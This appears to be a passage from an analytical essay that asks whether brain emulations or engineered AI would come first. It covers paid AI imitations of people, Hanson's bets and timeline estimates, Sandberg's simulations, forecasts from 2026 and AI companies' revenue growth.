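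The imitations also agreed with one another far more than real people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the imitations answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults. Pew used a low reasoning setting and an older model than Park's team did, so a better system might narrow these gaps. In Park and colleagues' fullest imitations, most such distortions were about half as large as in imitations based on demographics, but none disappeared.

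In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that imitations came within 2.1 points of real respondents on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a reason to publicise these failures. Still, the result fits the Columbia evidence that imitations do best where the answers are already widely available.

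### Who pays for a simulated person

Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Its clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy company CVS Health, which used 400,000 agentic twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims 85–99% accuracy, and Dina notes that these figures are the company's own. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, has said that Simile can predict about 80% of the questions that analysts ask on a company's earnings call, according to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026).

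How much customers pay is harder to find out. Inc. Russia reports that Simile announced a fivefold rise in revenue over five months but did not disclose the revenue itself, the number of clients or the size of any contract. CVS is one of Simile's best-known customers, but its investment arm has also put money into Simile, so CVS has a stake in the company's success.

Aaru, a competitor, builds simulated populations from demographic records, card purchases and similar data. Its customers include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY. It raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was under $10 million (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*). These valuations reflect what investors expect customers to pay in the future, which is weaker evidence of demand than what customers pay now.

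Ned Koh, co-founder of Aaru, which sells simulated people, admitted at a conference that the company had tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, the former head of the US central bank, and could not predict what they would do. "It doesn't matter how much data you have on somebody," he said. Both men have left decades of public statements.

Some companies sell the public access to chatbot copies of celebrities and experts. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a chatbot girlfriend based on her, at $1 a minute. *Fortune* reported that it took in more than $70,000 in a week of testing. A chatbot version of the motivational speaker Tony Robbins reportedly cost $99 a month in 2025. But a celebrity's likeness doesn't guarantee sales. In 2023 Meta reportedly paid celebrities millions of dollars to use their looks for a set of chatbot characters, and it withdrew the characters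 within a year.

Other customers want to talk to imitations of people who have died. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, used a website called Project December to build a chatbot of her from a short description and some of her old messages. In 2023 the Chinese company Super Brain charged about $1,400 to $2,800 for a basic avatar of a dead relative, according to AFP. The business can be precarious. StoryFile, an American company that lets families put questions to recorded videos of a relative, sought bankruptcy protection in 2024.

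### When likeness is the product

All these customers pay for likeness to real people. A widower wants the chatbot to sound like his wife, and a pollster wants simulated voters to be as ignorant and undecided as real ones. In Hanson's argument, by contrast, an employer copies a good accountant only as a way to get her skill, and would not mind if the copy had a different sense of humor.

Imitating people accurately can conflict with being useful for work. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 98% of the imitations correctly answered that the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of real adults. Pew counts this difference as a 46-point error, but a law firm would count the extra knowledge as an advantage. The imitations also chose "not sure" on only 4% of the opinion questions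 that offered it, while people chose it on 16%.

A good imitation of an ordinary person often has to perform worse than the model it runs on. An employer who wanted some accounts done would ask the model for them directly, without giving it an interview transcript of a person to imitate. The model can provide the skill without the person, whereas nobody knows how to extract an em's skill from the person emulated.

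Hanson argues that an em cheap enough to chat with a singer's fans would be cheap enough to do any job. His point applies only partly to CarynAI, a chatbot girlfriend built from a language model. The model can do many other jobs, as he would expect, but employers don't need it to imitate Caryn to do them.

Sometimes a customer wants a simulation whose answers differ from the real respondents' answers. Koh described an EY survey in which 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. By his account, only 20–30% actually do, and Aaru's simulation gave a figure of about 40%. Faithful emulations of the respondents would presumably have given the same wrong answers, unless EY had simulated an inheritance and observed what they did.

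The best test would be a job where resembling a particular person helps get the work done. Peng and colleagues mention programs that negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. A program that negotiates for a homeowner has to know what she would accept, although the economic games suggest that current imitations would often get this wrong. Copies of experts are another candidate. If a general chatbot costs $20 a month and the Robbins version costs $99, some customers will pay $79 more for the imitation. Part of that pays for his name, however, and nobody seems to have measured whether customers get better advice.

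The owner of the old dam that only one retired engineer understands could try this now by interviewing her for a week, giving the transcripts and her old notes to a language model, and asking it about the alarms. If it answered better than the same model with only the dam's manuals, that would be evidence of demand for a particular person's knowledge. An em would still have one advantage, since a scan might capture skills she uses but can't put into words.

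### Would anyone scan a brain to get this?

Tyler expected a simulated mind to have no applications until it worked, but someone defending the conditional claim can fairly reply that companies already pay for imitations that independent researchers find badly inaccurate. They can do this because the stakes are often low. A firm with 50 ideas for a new drink can use simulated customers to discard the worst 40 and test the rest on real people, and it loses little if one of the 40 was good. A developer with a partial or faulty emulation might look for buyers whose stakes are similarly low.

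But these customers pay far less for imitations than any emulation could cost. An average transcript is about 9,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge, so each reading costs less than 5 cents at an illustrative $5 per million tokens. Answering 200 questions, four at a time, takes 50 readings and costs a little over $2, plus the cost of the answers. Park's participants spent a median of 55 minutes on the survey stage. Running a human em for that long would cost about $37,000 at the $40,000 an hour estimated earlier.

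Even the small sums matter to buyers. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) says the center cut the sample for one of its surveys from 8,512 people to 6,700 because of the cost of running Opus 4.6.

Better accuracy would not justify paying much more for an emulated survey respondent, because the buyer can ask a real person instead. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for an interview, surveys and experiments that took about three hours, or roughly $20 an hour. The emulation's running cost would have to fall 2,000-fold to break even at that rate, and a destructive scan would also kill the respondent.

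The imitations are cheap because developers had already built language models for other purposes. Simile needed interviews and some further work, but it didn't have to pay for inventing the language model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of its backers, gave a similar reason for investing. He argued that developers train these models on the words of vast numbers of people, so "why simulate one 'person' when you could try to simulate a population?" An emulation company, by contrast, would have to develop the scanning and the cell models itself before it could sell even a bad copy of one person.

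Imitations may also take the customers that a company developing simulated minds would have sold to first. Market researchers and bereaved families tolerate faults better than hospitals or law firms do, and they can already buy imitations. For most of the dead, an imitation is the only option, because they left messages and photographs but no preserved brain. People who hope to wake up in a computer themselves might still pay for a brain scan, because a chatbot made from their letters might comfort their families but would not give them what they want.

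## Which was likely to come first

Demand for emulated workers doesn't make brains any easier to scan. Emulated minds could arrive before general AI only if they would take less time to develop anyway, or if funding sped up the work enough to overtake AI. Hanson thought emulation would take much less time, because he expected engineered AI to take centuries.

### Two to four centuries

Hanson told Horgan that ems need cheap computers, detailed brain scans and models of brain cells. He thought engineered AI would be much harder, because a mind contains a vast number of useful parts that people can't see by introspection, and programmers would have to reinvent them.

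To estimate how long that would take, he asked AI researchers he met socially how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human ability. Most said less than 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). He then extrapolated in a straight line:

years needed = 20 ÷ share of the distance covered in 20 years

A researcher who answered 10% implied 200 years, and one who answered 5% implied 400.

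The result depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's sample with a larger survey from 2016:

| Who answered | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, people with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
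| 2016 survey, answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents also said that progress was accelerating, which a straight-line projection doesn't account for. *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls slow progress in other AI one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book. It also repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson relied on informal surveys and rejected more careful ones.

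Carl Shulman had a deeper objection. A dollar growing by 10% a year takes 217 years to become $1 billion and only 24 more to become $10 billion. Someone who judged the job one-tenth done in year 217 and assumed steady progress would expect to wait nearly 2,000 more years. AI researchers' computing power had also been growing exponentially, by a factor of about a thousand in 20 years. Shulman calculated that 372 more years of falling computing prices and economic growth would multiply the computing available for one AI system by about 10⁵³, giving it vastly more than evolution needed to produce people. Much more plausibly, the researchers' sense of progress would have sped up as they got closer.

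Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts extrapolations like Hanson's with estimates that start from the resources a human brain uses, the available training data and the cost of giving a system feedback. Such an estimate would at least have included the growth in computing, which Hanson's question did not cover.

### What Hanson has bet

In 1994 Hanson called it "rather likely" that brain modelling would come before AI. He later bet on it at even odds against Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when artificial minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if most of that power then belongs to minds derived from brain emulations. Otherwise Fox wins. The stake is the value at that time of $3,000 invested in stock market funds on the day of the bet.

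Hanson accepted even odds, which suggests that he put the chance at 50% or more, conditional on artificial minds coming to dominate. He argued that people rarely redesign bacteria, cities, languages or legal codes from scratch, because each has adapted in detail to everything around it. The world economy has likewise adapted to human minds. He expected any new kind of mind that could inherit all the old detail to have a strong competitive advantage.

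In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expects his analysis in *The Age of Em* to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. These are estimates of how useful the analysis would be, not of how likely ems are to come first.

Hanson's bets about nearer dates have had mixed results. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), he staked $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of American income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. He also offered 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56% of the economy in 2012, would not rise above 5%. On 1 January 2025 he noted that he had won the labour bet. According to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), he lost another bet, that OpenAI's GPT language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers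 before 2025.

Both results can be right, because a few billion dollars is a lot for a new product but hardly affects a whole country's pay. Hanson correctly predicted that software would not quickly push people out of work, but he was wrong about how soon many people would pay for it.

In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He still expected a long wait after GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E appeared. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty, but was "pretty sure" it would not come within 30 years. Impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, and he says similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950. The notes for his interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast list a segment on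 reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years, which would be somewhat earlier than 2150, but this is only a segment title, not a stated forecast.

In the same article he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. That is a weaker claim than the one he made to Fox, since some other kind of engineered AI could reach human level before either.

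Robin Hanson has a similar bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before general AI that engineers build from scratch. Barnett put the question to forecasters on Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett on whether ems*. In autumn 2024, they gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Only 71 people had taken part, but 3% is far from even odds.

### The abacus and Stonehenge

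In an online argument about whether to fund emulation research, a critic asked Tyler whether he was more than 90% sure that engineered AI would come first, even though smart people like Hanson disagreed. Tyler answered "yes, sure".

Tyler's critics thought his essay didn't justify this. Nobody disputed his argument that engineered AI would be easier to build, but developers would first have to understand what to build, a step that emulation avoids. One critic said that an abacus being easier to build than Stonehenge doesn't mean it came first. Another pointed out that a donor also needs to know how much extra money would change the odds, which Tyler had not discussed.

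Tyler replied that he didn't have to measure the two difficulties, because engineering almost always beats wholesale scanning. He also thought people already knew some of the abstract principles behind intelligence, such as compression, which he said is to brains what lift is to wings.

Compression means describing data in less space, and it is closely related to prediction. If a program assigns probability p to the next word of a text, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that word. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A program that predicts text well can therefore store it compactly. Tyler argued that a machine that could predict the consequences of its actions would have much of what people mean by intelligence.

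The critics objected that no program can find the shortest description of everything. Tyler suggested searching through all the short programs and abandoning any that ran for more than an hour. One critic calculated that searching the programs up to 24 bits long would take almost 400 years if a tenth of them got stuck. Tyler answered that he had only meant to show the search was possible.

They also argued that much of human intelligence is knowledge of a particular environment. A robot butler, for example, has to know what words mean to the people it serves, and that knowledge is in human brains.

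Language models fit Tyler's principle better than his critics expected, since developers train them largely to predict the next piece of text. The critics were right that a useful machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge about people, but developers could get much of it from books and websites without scanning a brain. Tyler didn't explain in advance how they would do this, so it was still fair to ask how he could be so sure.

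### Stealing the technology

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats AI and emulation as two of several routes to machines that greatly exceed human ability. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary and discussion of part of the book, reports that he thought steady progress could deliver the three technologies needed for emulation by very roughly mid-century. He also points out that AI developers could copy the brain to different degrees. An AI that used only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a person.

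Experts disagreed about how much emulation would matter. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Of the people who attended conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole-brain emulation, but none of the most cited AI researchers who replied did. The question was about contributions, not dates, but the most cited researchers evidently didn't regard emulation as a serious competitor.

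A participant in the reading group compared emulation to stealing technology that an advanced civilisation kept locked up nearby. Getting better at picking the lock would produce nothing useful until it opened. The comparison makes it easier to imagine emulations arriving suddenly, while engineered AI still looks far away.

### A hundred thousand guesses

Sandberg tried to put dates on emulation by treating it as a race between three technologies. In each of his 100,000 scenarios, a computer program chose at random:

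- how much detail an em needs, usually something near a detailed electrical model of each neuron
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for computing prices, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off
- a starting date for serious scanning research, within 30 years of 2014
- how long scanning would then take, typically about ten years
- how long the neuroscience would take, with a much wider spread

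An em arrives once the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready. Of the scenarios that succeed, a quarter do so before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become good enough.

These dates are uncertain because they depend on the computing data and price trend used. When Sandberg used an older set of computing data, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of scenarios never reached an em. When he let computing prices fall at a constant rate instead of levelling off, the median moved to 2115, because the long-run rate was slower than the recent one.

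Money affects the model's results only through the computing budget. In the 56% of scenarios where hardware is the last technology to arrive, a project with a bigger budget gets its em sooner. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every eight years, spending $1 billion instead of $1 million shortens the wait by 24 years. In the other scenarios, scanning or neuroscience arrives last, so a bigger computing budget doesn't help. Sandberg didn't estimate how much spending would speed up scanning or neuroscience, and testing whether markets could bring ems forward would require that estimate.

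The first em might also be too expensive to compete with human workers. Sandberg suggests that ems would start to compete when the hardware for one costs about $1 million, but if hardware is the last technology to arrive, the first em would cost between $1 million and $1 billion. He left out the price of electricity, although some of his early ems would use more electricity than the world generated in 2010.

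Sandberg's dates show how strongly the ordering claim depends on when general AI arrives:

| If general AI arrives in | Chance that an em was first, if ems are possible |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.4% |
| 2053 | 25% |
| 2064 | 50% |
| 2080 | 75% |

This calculation treats the two dates as independent, and each chance falls by a fifth if one includes the scenarios where computers never become good enough. With Hanson's date of 2150 for AI, ems would very probably come first. With 2056, the date implied by the full 2016 survey, the chance is only about 30%. Someone could therefore agree with Hanson about scanning, cell models and hardware but reject the claim that ems would come first because they expect faster progress in AI.

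### Dates from 2026

Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, provided that researchers first emulate an animal such as a young zebrafish. He says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten the wait very much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve brain tissue and chemistry that computers can't speed up.

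Forecasts for general AI vary more, partly because people define it differently. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a much harder standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did exist by then, the median date was 2050.

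| Forecast | What has to exist | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | A first general AI system | 2032 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals at almost all mental work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Sandberg | A human emulation | 2064, if possible |
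| Hanson | Human-level AI | About 2150 |

The wording of a question can shift these dates by decades. In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task more than 60 years before machines could do every occupation, even though an occupation is a set of tasks.

If we use the strictest definition of general AI and Schons's optimistic date for emulation, the two look about equally far away. But Schons's generic em would have no professional training, while the experts' AI would outperform nearly every accountant and lawyer. An em's developer would also start losing customers to AI long before AI could do everything.

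Opinions can also change quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents didn't work yet and would need another decade, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Hanson's experience in 1983 is a reason not to trust such reactions too much, but forecasts made before them may be no more reliable.

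### Paid at every step

AI developers could sell early versions of their systems. OpenAI began charging for access to GPT-3 in 2020. The model often made things up, but people still found uses for drafts and suggestions they could check.

Early sales can greatly reduce how much outside investors have to risk. Suppose a technology needs four versions, costing $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. If each version earns enough to pay for the next, outside investors need to risk only $10 million. If nothing sells until the fourth version works, they have to risk $11.1 billion, and they get no evidence from customers along the way.

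AI companies haven't financed themselves this neatly, but their revenue has grown fast. A comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* cites Anthropic's own figures for annualised revenue of $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing anonymous sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026, though a report from the month before had said only that it was above $40 billion.

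Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. It isn't profit, and it can't have paid for everything, given the hundreds of billions that large technology firms are spending on data centres. Investors still put up much of the money but, unlike investors in human emulation, they could see customers paying for the current version when they decided whether to fund the next one.

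The products also became more capable. METR, a research group, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025, though a later correction lowered some recent results by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Because models fail half the time at these lengths, the figures don't show how long a job a firm can safely hand over.

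People disagree about whether any of this is general AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI.

### How much of Hanson's argument survives

Hanson hasn't lost his bet with Fox, because artificial minds don't yet control more computing power than people do. He also proposed a sensible test of his views on AI. He compares spending on human workers with spending on AI, and says we should worry about displacement once AI's share is high. On the largest figures above, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $135 billion a year. That is roughly 0.4% of the $33 trillion wage bill from 2008, and a smaller share of today's.

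But he also described AI's share as rising "very slowly", which is no longer true. Anthropic's revenue grew about 65-fold in 18 months, if Reuters' source is right. The pace of improvement since 2020 is also very hard to reconcile with a subfield covering 5% or 10% of the distance in 20 years. His claim that human-level AI won't come within 30 years might be right under a strict definition, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts say 2050, but his median of 2150 looks much too late.

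Ems would come first on Schons's optimistic date only if engineered AI fell short of general ability for another 20 years or so. AI progress could stall for that long if training data ran out or investors lost patience. However, emulation research would have to keep advancing during the stall, even though it already relies on AI to trace neurons and would suffer from any shortage of chips or money that held AI back. If general AI arrived and then quickly solved emulation, general AI would still have come first.

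The evidence supports Hanson's claim about incentives much better. He said that investors would put large sums into anything that could do paid mental work for less than the human wage, and they have done so with AI, even while it was unreliable. Nobody has offered employers an em, so the AI boom can't show whether they would have hired one in a world without language models. It does show that investors put more money into pursuing a large reward once a product can earn part of it early. Investors in emulation would have had to wait for nearly all of the reward.

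Even his argument to Fox was partly right. A system that inherits the detail of human minds has a great advantage, and language models have inherited a lot of that detail from human writing, including how people argue, write contracts and complain to customer service. But the bet depends on whether the winning minds are closer to a copy of a particular brain's connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals, and by that test a language model would count for Fox.
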